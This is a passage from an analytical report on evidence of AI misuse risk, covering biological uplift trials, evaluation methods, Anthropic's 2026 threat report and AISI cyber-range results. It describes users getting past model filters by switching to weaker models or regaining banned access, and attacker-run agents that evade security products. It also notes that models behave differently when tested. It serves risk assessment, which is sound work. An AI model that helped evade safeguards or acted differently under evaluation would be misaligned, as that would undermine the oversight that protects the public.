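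The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out that a fixed historical baseline, though clear and consistent, could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. That drawback is real, but it isn't much of a reason to stop tracking the total, since a developer can report its model's risk against both baselines.

Kapoor and colleagues' complaint still applies. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still failed to compare models systematically with existing tools. They recommended that developers regularly check whether small increases over several releases had added up to enough to justify changing their decisions.

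### What each kind of test can show

The cheapest tests are question benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with answers that a computer can usually mark. They mainly measure knowledge and are most useful for ruling out abilities, since a model that fails questions much easier than a harmful task probably can't do the task. A high score is harder to interpret because, as Schuett and colleagues pointed out, the model may have memorised the test, and even if it has the ability, users may not manage to draw it out or benefit from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once many score near the top, and that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them.

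Agent tasks take more work to build. Testers give the model tools and a goal, then check whether it reaches the goal. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, the model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Success shows that the model can carry out the work as well as describe it. But the practice computer may be undefended, and its designers may have planted the flaw to make the exercise solvable. The U.S. AI Safety Institute treated scores on such exercises mainly as a way to compare models. It thought attacks on real-world software could provide more direct evidence of the danger.

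Many agent tasks test only one step of an attack. Failure can be more informative than success on these tasks, because an attacker who can't complete a necessary step can't complete the attack, while success at one step shows little about the rest.

In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers to find out what a model or its safeguards would allow. A biosecurity specialist, for example, might question a model and grade its answers against a written standard. The specialist can follow up a promising answer or try another approach, which a fixed benchmark doesn't allow. The results vary with the team's membership, instructions, tools and number of rounds, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research questioning whether they are reproducible. Experts may also get more from a model than a novice would, because they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. Companies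 may struggle to find suitable experts because governments and specialists closely guard some knowledge about weapons.

Uplift trials address that difficulty by testing the people as well as the model. The organisers assign participants to work with or without AI help, ideally at random, and compare how many in each group complete the task. The U.S. AI Safety Institute considered testing a person and a model together the only way to get a directly meaningful result when they work so closely that their contributions can't be separated.

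Small trials give very uncertain results. If the success rate rises from 10% to 25% in a trial with 100 people in each group, the margin of error on that 15-point rise is about ten percentage points. With the same success rates but only 20 people in each group, the margin is about 23 points, which is too wide to distinguish a large uplift from none. A headline reporting "no significant uplift" may therefore mean only that the trial was small.

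Trials also differ from real attacks in ways that adding participants would not fix. Volunteers may have less time and motivation than attackers, and for safety they work on a substitute, such as a harmless organism or a simulated laboratory. Results also depend on the comparison group's tools, since a trial measures what the model adds to ordinary research if that group has only a search engine, but what it adds to older AI if the group also has last year's chatbot.

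Reports of real misuse have the most serious drawback of any of these sources of evidence, because someone has to attempt harm before there is anything to report. They can show who the attackers are and how often they try, which none of the other tests can measure. But only some harms have many reported incidents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* finds strong evidence from many incidents for cyber attacks and fraud, whereas the evidence on catastrophic risks comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgement. Real incidents also lack a comparison group, so investigators have to guess what the attacker would have managed without AI.

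### Why a failed test may not be reassuring

Testers may have a few weeks, a fixed budget and limited access to the model. A determined attacker may have months, and can use tricks that others discover after the model's release. If the testers try less hard than the attacker will, the model's failure in the test is weak evidence that the attacker will fail.

Repetition alone can greatly raise the chance that a model completes a harmful task. Suppose it succeeds in 2% of independent attempts. Testers who try ten times have about an 82% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who tries 200 times has about a 98% chance of at least one. Repetition matters most when the attacker can easily recognise a success and has little to lose from a failure, as in some cyber attacks, and less when every attempt uses up scarce materials or risks arrest.

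The U.S. AI Safety Institute advised testers to get the best performance they could from a model by changing the instructions they give it, adding software tools or training it further. If they still can't match an attacker's resources, they should allow for the gap when they interpret the result. They can also compensate by giving a red team extra access to the model or an easier version of the task. Failure after a serious effort at a task easier than the real one is much more reassuring than failure after a brief effort at a hard task.

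Tests can also overstate danger. The institute warned that a simple benchmark may suggest a dangerous ability that more realistic tests do not confirm. Simple tests were mainly useful for ruling danger out, but they are becoming less able to do so. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, several developers report that their evaluations no longer rule out "high" biological misuse risks. This doesn't prove that the risk is high, and the document lists research into threat profiles and uplift among the priorities for finding out.

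### Anthropic's September 2026 threat report

Much of the public evidence on real misuse comes from AI companies, which can see what their own customers ask for. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report covers hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons development, and distillation, which means using one model's output to train another. Those involved included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money, spyware sellers, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals.

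The cases are good evidence that such people use AI and of what they use it for. A single well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that no one would try something. But the cases are poor evidence of how common misuse is, because Anthropic selected the most notable and novel ones and stated that they "aren't typical misuse". For example, Anthropic found that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations it described, but the share among all cyber attacks that involve AI could be much lower.

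The company could also describe only the misuse it detected on its own models, which leaves out people who escaped its monitoring, used a competitor's model or ran an open-weight model on their own computers. Anthropic wrote that the misuse cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that none involved its Fable or Mythos-class models except one case of illicit distillation. Finding so few cases on those models could mean that the safeguards worked, as Anthropic suggested for cyber misuse of Mythos, that fewer attackers had access, or that some attackers went unnoticed.

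Anthropic also tried to judge uplift, which it described as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, by looking at the speed, scale and depth of each operation. Its investigators had access to details that no outside researcher could see, such as which parts of an operation the attacker had handed to the model. But they could not observe the same attacker working without AI, so their uplift findings are informed judgements rather than measurements like those from a trial. The company also has a commercial interest in how the public sees both its models' abilities and its success in policing them. Comparable reports from other developers, police forces and victims would help show which of its findings hold more widely.

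## Biological attacks

Biological attacks come first on the British list of misuse risks, and AI companies give them similar prominence. Every safety framework that a leading developer had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). (LLMs, or large language models, are the general-purpose systems behind chatbots.) Although nobody is publicly known to have carried out a biological attack with AI's help, the risk gets priority because of how bad an attack could be and because of a belief about why attacks have been so rare.

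Unlike a bomb, which harms the people near it, a virus can keep spreading long after its release. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to about 2,000 in total after ten rounds of infection and about two million after twenty. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or avoid each other, but COVID-19 showed how far one can spread first. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) says that biological risks "regularly top the National Risk Register", the official list of emergencies that Britain might face. That ranking includes natural epidemics, so it is better evidence of how severe biological emergencies are than of how likely an attack is. Toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, can also be used as biological weapons, but they don't pass from person to person.

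One explanation for why biological attacks have been rare is that few people have had the necessary skill. A common example is Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese sect with trained scientists. It tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed, then killed people on the Tokyo underground with a nerve agent. If lack of skill held such groups back, an AI that gives anyone expert advice could matter a great deal. Anthropic added that other obstacles have been shrinking, because synthetic DNA has become cheaper and standard laboratory kits and equipment are easier to get. The company still placed biological attacks among low-probability, high-impact scenarios and acknowledged that its staff debate how large the risk is.

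### Novices and experts

Warnings about AI and biology combine two claims that need separate evidence. One is that general-purpose models help people with little training reproduce a known threat. The other is that these models, or AI tools trained specifically on biological data, help experts create a new one.

AI that helps novices would increase the number of people able to attempt a biological attack, but they would be copying threats that public health agencies already know about and may have tests or vaccines for. AI that helps experts would add far fewer attackers, most of whom already have colleagues and a laboratory, but they might develop a new pathogen or toxin that gets past existing defences. A trial with students therefore shows little about what a virologist would gain from the same model.

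Anthropic's precautions changed in line with this distinction. In 2025 it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people who had a basic scientific education. In its tests, Opus 4 was still well below the point where it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. By September 2026 Anthropic could no longer give that assurance about its latest models, and it had launched Claude Fable 5 with limits on a wide range of dual-use biology questions. It described the limits as a precaution taken because the evidence had become uncertain.

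### Trials of planning

Most of the early trials asked people to write plans. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the American research organisation RAND, reports one of the first. Small teams spent up to seven weeks planning a hypothetical attack. Some had only the internet, while others also had a language model from 2023. Experts then scored how workable the plans were, and there was no statistically significant difference between the two groups' scores.

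OpenAI published a larger trial the same month, January 2024. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in it, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant. If the difference between the groups was real, it suggests that people who could already judge an answer got more from the model.

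These two studies gave rise to the common claim that chatbots add nothing beyond what a search engine provides. Even when they were published, the studies supported only a weaker claim, because their groups were small enough to miss a moderate effect. They also tested models that developers have long since replaced. The RAND researchers thought it prudent to keep watching the technology.

Anthropic's 2025 trial produced a much larger difference. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group used basic internet resources, and the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved. Anthropic reported that participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high on average as those with only the internet. Their plans also contained substantially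 fewer critical failures.

The ratio compares marks on a written plan, so it doesn't mean that an attacker with Claude would be 2.53 times as likely to succeed. A plan can get marks for many easy steps and still fail because of one mistake, so the drop in critical failures is probably more informative. It is also hard to say how much of the change since RAND's study came from better models. Anthropic described the two studies' designs as similar and credited advances in the technology, but the tasks and marking also differed.

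Anthropic called its trial an imperfect substitute for a real attempt, which would also depend on materials, persistence and "tacit knowledge". Tacit knowledge, which an essay can't measure, includes skills that are hard to put into words, such as knowing by eye when a reaction is ready, and habits that experienced staff pass on but never write down.

### Trials in the laboratory

In 2024 Anthropic ran an experiment in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures with real equipment, some using Claude and some using only the internet. The company saw no sign that Claude helped. However, everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many had suggested. The experiment was too small and the procedures too simple to show much more than that.

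*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a far larger trial that followed in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. Four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

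The participants worked on five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that doesn't cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, which was how many participants completed the three central tasks.

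Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes in total, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter and with AI multiplying it by 2.6. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would more often than not have failed to detect it.

The partial results were more favourable to AI. People who had it did better on four of the five tasks, and more of them completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. On the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 62.5%, and the difference was statistically significant. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

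Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models probably gave novices a modest advantage. They may have had no effect, but a very large effect is unlikely.

The participants' chat records suggest why the advantage was small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but when a task involved designing and assembling DNA, they often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI placed their first orders sooner but were about as likely as the others to order the right things. Heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to check. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource,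 ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI lost some confidence in it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial also suggests that people without scientific training can do such work. Five people with no teacher and no AI completed the central tasks in eight weeks, though they had a stocked laboratory and permission to use it, which an attacker might lack.

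### Knowledge without skill

Models' test scores have improved faster than these results suggest. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude went from below the level of leading experts to comfortably above it within a year on a set of questions about solving problems in a virology laboratory, even though the experts had answered questions in their own specialities.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that frontier models had passed its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). The same models still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes, from start to finish. The institute cautioned that results from controlled tests may not apply to real work.

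That weakness matches the laboratory trial, in which models misled people most often on DNA design. Better models could remove it. Checking a genetic sequence involves no physical work, so a 2025 finding that models do it badly is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It would be riskier to assume that better models will also make up for a lack of physical skills, since a novice still has to carry out the instructions, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem accurately enough for the model to help.

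### Biological AI tools

The second claim, about experts, often involves biological AI tools, which learn from data such as protein structures or genetic sequences rather than mostly from ordinary text. AlphaFold, the best-known example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. Other tools propose new proteins with properties the user requests. Drug researchers value these tools because they can narrow a huge number of possible molecules to a few worth making.

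The same ability could help someone look for a more harmful toxin. But someone would still have to make each suggested molecule and test it, and most may fail. These tools therefore help most when the user already has a laboratory, the training to judge the output and time to test several candidates. A better design would hardly help a novice who can't yet grow cells.

General-purpose models may reduce the training needed to use the specialised tools. A scientist who can't program can ask a chatbot to write the software that connects a database to a design tool, or an AI agent can run the whole process. A safety test of only the general-purpose model or only the specialised tool could miss what the two can do together. In a 2024 paper, Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and his co-authors called for US federal oversight of the most worrying biological AI models,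 including reviews before release, as EconoTimes reported.

Trials have produced much less evidence about experts than about novices. Half the people in OpenAI's 2024 trial were experts, but they answered written questions using a now-obsolete model. An uplift trial in which specialists tried to create something dangerous would itself be dangerous, and the results might be too sensitive to publish. The best public information comes from tasks that working scientists have given to AI companies' models.

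### Five cases from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic knew of no company that had previously published such evidence from its own platform. All the users had accessed Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and Anthropic banned the accounts it found.

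One investigation began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research on changes that would make a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. It appeared to come from civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to an unauthorised service with dozens of life scientists among its users. The company shut down the service's access, but the operator regained it within days. Claude later helped edit papers from the same research. The papers described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function.

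Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how an animal virus adapts to mammals. The plan was at an early stage but included experiments that could have produced a virus with greater pandemic potential. Anthropic's filters blocked this subject on its stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones. Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, far less than a stronger model could have given.

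In the third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. The research aimed to weaken a virus by identifying which of its genes disable the body's defences. The filter allowed the request because of that aim, though the same knowledge would also help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen those genes.

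In one of the last two cases, a researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of molecules from animal venoms, and then a system that generated improved versions. The stated goal was new painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the system could also have produced paralysing compounds. In the other case, a researcher redesigned several toxins by computer for a national research programme, and told Claude to keep the descriptions of some of the proteins vague in progress reports. Anthropic's filter hardly interfered with either project, because the company had built it to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, and these researchers were experts working on new molecules.

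Anthropic did not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. It concluded that requests alone do not reliably reveal a user's intent in such technical dual-use work. Even the researcher may not know the true purpose of the work. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of scientists to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

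Some of the warning signs are weaker than they look. The scientists concealed where they were, but anyone using Claude from a country without access has to do that, whatever their research. Vague progress reports might reflect commercial or state secrecy. A military institute also has legitimate reasons to study viruses, since soldiers catch them. The signs are stronger evidence in combination, and Anthropic could see more context than it published, but an outside reader can't tell which of the five projects, if any, had a harmful purpose.

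It is uncertain whether these cases are misuse, since misuse requires harmful intent. Anthropic took them as evidence that state-linked researchers want American models for dual-use work, but said they were not evidence of an imminent attack. It examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

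The cases show that AI help for experts has moved beyond answering questions. But they provide almost no evidence about novices, because every user described was a working scientist.

### The dispute over tacit skill

Sceptics doubt that even excellent advice can replace laboratory practice. The 2025 trial supports their view because about 95% of the people with AI failed to finish the central tasks, despite having a full laboratory for eight weeks. Aum Shinrikyo also failed despite having educated members, which suggests that general scientific knowledge was not enough.

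In a 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey argued that safety assessments had overstated the importance of tacit knowledge. In their view, people could put much of this knowledge into words, and models had learned a good deal of it from written sources. They tested three models released in 2024 and reported that all three could accurately guide a user through a demanding virology procedure. If they are right, companies that had relied on the difficulty of laboratory work were underestimating the risk.

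Brent and McKelvey's test shows that models could give good instructions, but not whether a beginner could follow them. The trial by Hong and colleagues is stronger evidence on that question because it measured what beginners achieved, and it used newer models. Its results support the sceptics as far as the summer of 2025 is concerned. They also support part of the reply to the sceptics, because people with AI got further through the procedures, and an attacker who reaches the later steps may eventually finish if he continues beyond the trial's eight weeks.

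The tacit-skill argument also applies less to experts, who already have the skill. A model could help a virologist by saving a month of reading or design work, without teaching any bench technique. The novice trials therefore bear on only one of the two claims, and they are not enough to conclude that AI poses no biological risk.

### Materials and unrepresentative tests

Even a skilled person needs materials, equipment and a place to work, but public trials mostly don't test the ability to obtain them. In the 2025 laboratory trial the organisers supplied everything, while in Anthropic's acquisition trial the participants only had to describe how they would get what they needed. Neither design can measure how often a real attempt would end because a supplier refused an order or became suspicious. Britain asks companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders, though EconoTimes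 noted in October 2026 that this guidance was still voluntary.

Anthropic replied that falling prices and standard kits are eroding this barrier. That is a reason to expect the barrier to matter less in future, but it doesn't show that it has gone. It also means that some of the increase in risk would have happened without AI, and analysts shouldn't count that part as uplift. However, cheaper materials and AI can reinforce each other, because a model can explain what to do with the materials to people who would otherwise have little use for them.

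Critics object that the tests don't resemble attacks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, describes a study of 57 novices who worked entirely on computers. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks, usually one each. A design like this can measure whether a model helps a beginner answer hard questions, but not how the beginner would cope when a cell culture dies for no obvious reason.

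Unrealistic trial conditions can understate the danger as well as exaggerate it. Participants in the laboratory trial worked alone, could use their AI models only during four-hour sessions and could not ask a friend or hire an expert. A determined group would have none of those limits, but it would have to work in secret, with dangerous material and perhaps with poor equipment. Nobody knows how these differences balance out, so a trial's success rate should not be used directly to estimate how often attacks would succeed.

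### Who would try?

The remaining doubt is whether many attackers would want to start an epidemic. Most terrorists have relied on simpler weapons, and a contagious disease might kill an attacker's own supporters. If hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic, making it easier would not raise the risk much.

Even a small number of groups willing to attempt a biological attack could create a substantial risk. Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups attempt one over a decade and each has a 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is about 10%. If AI raises each group's chance to 3%, the chance of at least one success rises to about 26%, even though no new group has decided to try. Both figures would be zero if no group made an attempt.

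Intelligence agencies are better placed than AI companies or biologists to estimate that number. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned about AI in his annual speech on 13 October 2026. His greatest concern about its misuse was that terrorists would develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI could "change the stakes".

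McCallum said this had not yet happened, according to CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026). Besides warning about the creation of new threats, he worried that AI could make relatively unskilled attackers more capable unless governments put effective limits on the technology.

Reuters reported that MI5 has caught would-be attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods, but nothing in the report connects them with biology. McCallum may have had secret intelligence about terrorists' interest in biological weapons, or he may have been relying on public studies. MI5 has set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on the AI Security Institute and other agencies, so that people who know what attackers want can work with people who know what the models can do.

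## Cyber attacks

Criminals and spies already use AI to break into computers, so there is far more real-world evidence about cyber attacks than about the other harms on the British list. Many people attempt these attacks, and victims, police and security firms investigate them afterwards. AI companies can also see some of the attackers' work as it happens.

Researchers can also rehearse a cyber attack safely, in a way they can't rehearse an epidemic. They build a simulated network, have a model attack it, and use a computer to check whether the model got in.

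### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is an attack in which someone enters a computer network without permission. Attackers first choose a target and study it, for example by finding out which of its computers are connected to the internet. They then prepare tools, such as malicious software or an email that seems to come from a colleague. They get in by tricking an employee, using a stolen password or exploiting a flaw in a program. The first computer they reach is rarely the one they want, so they look for more passwords and move through the network. Finally, they copy data, lock it for ransom or do damage, sometimes to physical equipment. They try to avoid detection throughout.

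AI can help at every stage, but in different ways. The examples below come from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report.

| Stage | What AI mainly changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and studying targets | Scale | One group's agents surveyed government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia |
| Preparing tools | Speed and required skill | Agents searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock |
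| Getting in | Scale | One attacker tried the same approach on about 30 AI companies in four days |
| Moving through the network | Speed and required skill | An intruder went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours |
| Taking data | Speed and scale | Agents extracted and sorted hundreds of gigabytes |
| Avoiding detection | Speed | Agents rebuilt malicious software whenever a security product recognised it |

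Anthropic thought that this help across the whole attack mattered more than the much-discussed danger of AI producing new exploits, or ways to take advantage of software flaws. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had expected something similar. Its analysts forecast in 2025 that AI would "almost certainly" keep making parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, and attacks more frequent and intense. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency's annual review, added that AI was unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally.

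### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and recorded 13,873 matches.

The accounts mostly used Claude before or around the break-in. About 69% used it to develop tools, usually malicious software, and 84% used it to avoid detection. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. This pattern shifted slightly between the first and second halves of the year. Instances of tool development fell by 12%, while instances of searching for user accounts on a system, which usually means the attacker is already inside, rose by 8.9%.

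The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the threat the person posed, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

The score is the sum of three parts, so an account can score highly even if one of them is missing. Someone who has built working malicious software but has no known victim still gets points for intent and for the model's help. This suits a company deciding whom to investigate, but it doesn't estimate expected harm, which would be zero if an attack had no chance of success. Guru and colleagues stressed that their scores do not predict whether attacks will succeed.

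The increase in risk is also less certain than it looks from the two percentages. Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection may have contributed to it. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the figures cover only attackers whom Anthropic caught and understood. Their scoring also gives activities such as movement through a network some of its highest weights, which may partly explain why they called such movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker.

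Guru and colleagues found that an attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the attacker's risk score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The number of methods an attacker used was an equally poor guide to risk. The median account used 16, a number that they said might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years earlier.

### The human part in three espionage campaigns

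The most dangerous attackers differed from the others in how much of the attack they handed over to AI. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group that had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The group used 30 methods from the catalogue, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, yet Guru and colleagues gave it the maximum score of 100.

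The group's distinctive contribution was software built around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that let the agent run hacking tools itself instead of suggesting commands for a person to type. The agent looked for weaknesses, broke in, moved through networks and took data, and it decided what to do next and what to collect.

By September 2026, Anthropic had found attackers working in the same way in every class it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In most of the operations it described, people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, and AI agents did much of the work in between.

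One Russian espionage campaign targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reports linking the attacker to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian hacking group. The targets included ministries, embassies and makers of drone parts. The attacker took more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government agency.

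AI agents in this campaign set up websites for deceptive emails, sent the emails and watched for people who fell for them. Other agents checked whether security products had begun to recognise the attacker's malware and, if so, kept altering it until none did. The human operators directed the intrusions and stepped into the automated work mainly to revise the agents' instructions. Defenders used to slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, which forced the attackers to spend time making new ones. Anthropic argued that a capable attacker could now, at least in theory, replace tools faster than defenders learn to recognise them.

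In another campaign, a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates. The group's AI agents kept notes between sessions so they could resume an operation, and some kept working while their owners were away. One line of work uncovered more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment within a month. The members built the system, read its results and took part in intrusions after it had found a way in. They did this hands-on work only against victims in China, although their agents also attempted intrusions abroad.

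Anthropic concluded from its cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The two espionage campaigns are weak support for that, because the Russian operators were probably professionals and one of the students had been an intern at a security company. A better example is a French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026 and obtained about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The espionage campaigns do show that a few trained people can now sustain work that would previously have taken a much larger team.

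### Cyber ranges in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that fully autonomous attacks were still limited. Tests over the following ten months showed that AI models' abilities were changing quickly.

Some of the most informative tests use a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to take over from start to finish. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

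AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. It has stronger security controls than the April range. AISI had planted a way in on its earlier ranges but not on this one, so a model had to find a weakness the designers had overlooked.

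AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the new range without human help in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model failed every time.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

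GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 attempts would happen less than 5% of the time if the model's true success rate on this network were below about 78%. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. It judged the results consistent with the "Critical" rating that OpenAI had given both models for cyber capability.

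The test conditions limit what the results show about real networks. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. The results are more relevant to someone who steals a model or defeats its safeguards. They also give some warning about open-weight models, whose users can remove safeguards. In 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best closed models on AISI's cyber tests. Later AISI tests found a smaller gap, but AISI cautioned that this didn't show whether open-weight models would match the most recent jumps in ability.

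The test also had no active defenders. In a well-run company, staff who notice strange activity can disconnect a computer or cancel a password, and an attacker may lose hours of progress. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes as a head start. The test is therefore weaker evidence about the early part of an attack than about what the models can do once they have a foothold.

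Even with those limits, the results make February's account of what models can do unaided out of date. They don't show that criminals now carry out fully autonomous attacks, because that also depends on who can use such models and what defences the victims have. Most of the attackers Anthropic described in September still chose their targets themselves, and none used its most capable models.

The speed of change has surprised AISI too. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold out for much longer. AISI also tracks a "time horizon", the length of cyber task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. By February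 2026 its estimate of the doubling time, for 80% reliability, was 4.7 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Later models exceeded even the faster trend.

Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports on tests in which models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier, "Elite". This suggests that a model that can take over a well-built company network may still fail against the best-protected targets.

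### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

The predicted rise in AI attacks did not appear for several months. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform cyber attack and defence within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that by late September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen attackers exploit flaws at a rate that matched the number being discovered.

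Three weeks later the NCSC reported that it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using freely available agent software, originally meant for security testing, with cheap open models or model access bought from illegal resellers. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents.

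The two November statements probably describe different things. Horne's was about the many flaws that AI was newly uncovering. In the later one, the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses under attack was new, and that the tools let attackers do nothing they could not typically have done before. The agents were faster, more thorough and cheaper to run than a person, and they learned from failure immediately. In the formula for expected harm, AI seems to have raised the number of attempts and the chance of finding a neglected weakness, while the damage from each success may have stayed about the same.

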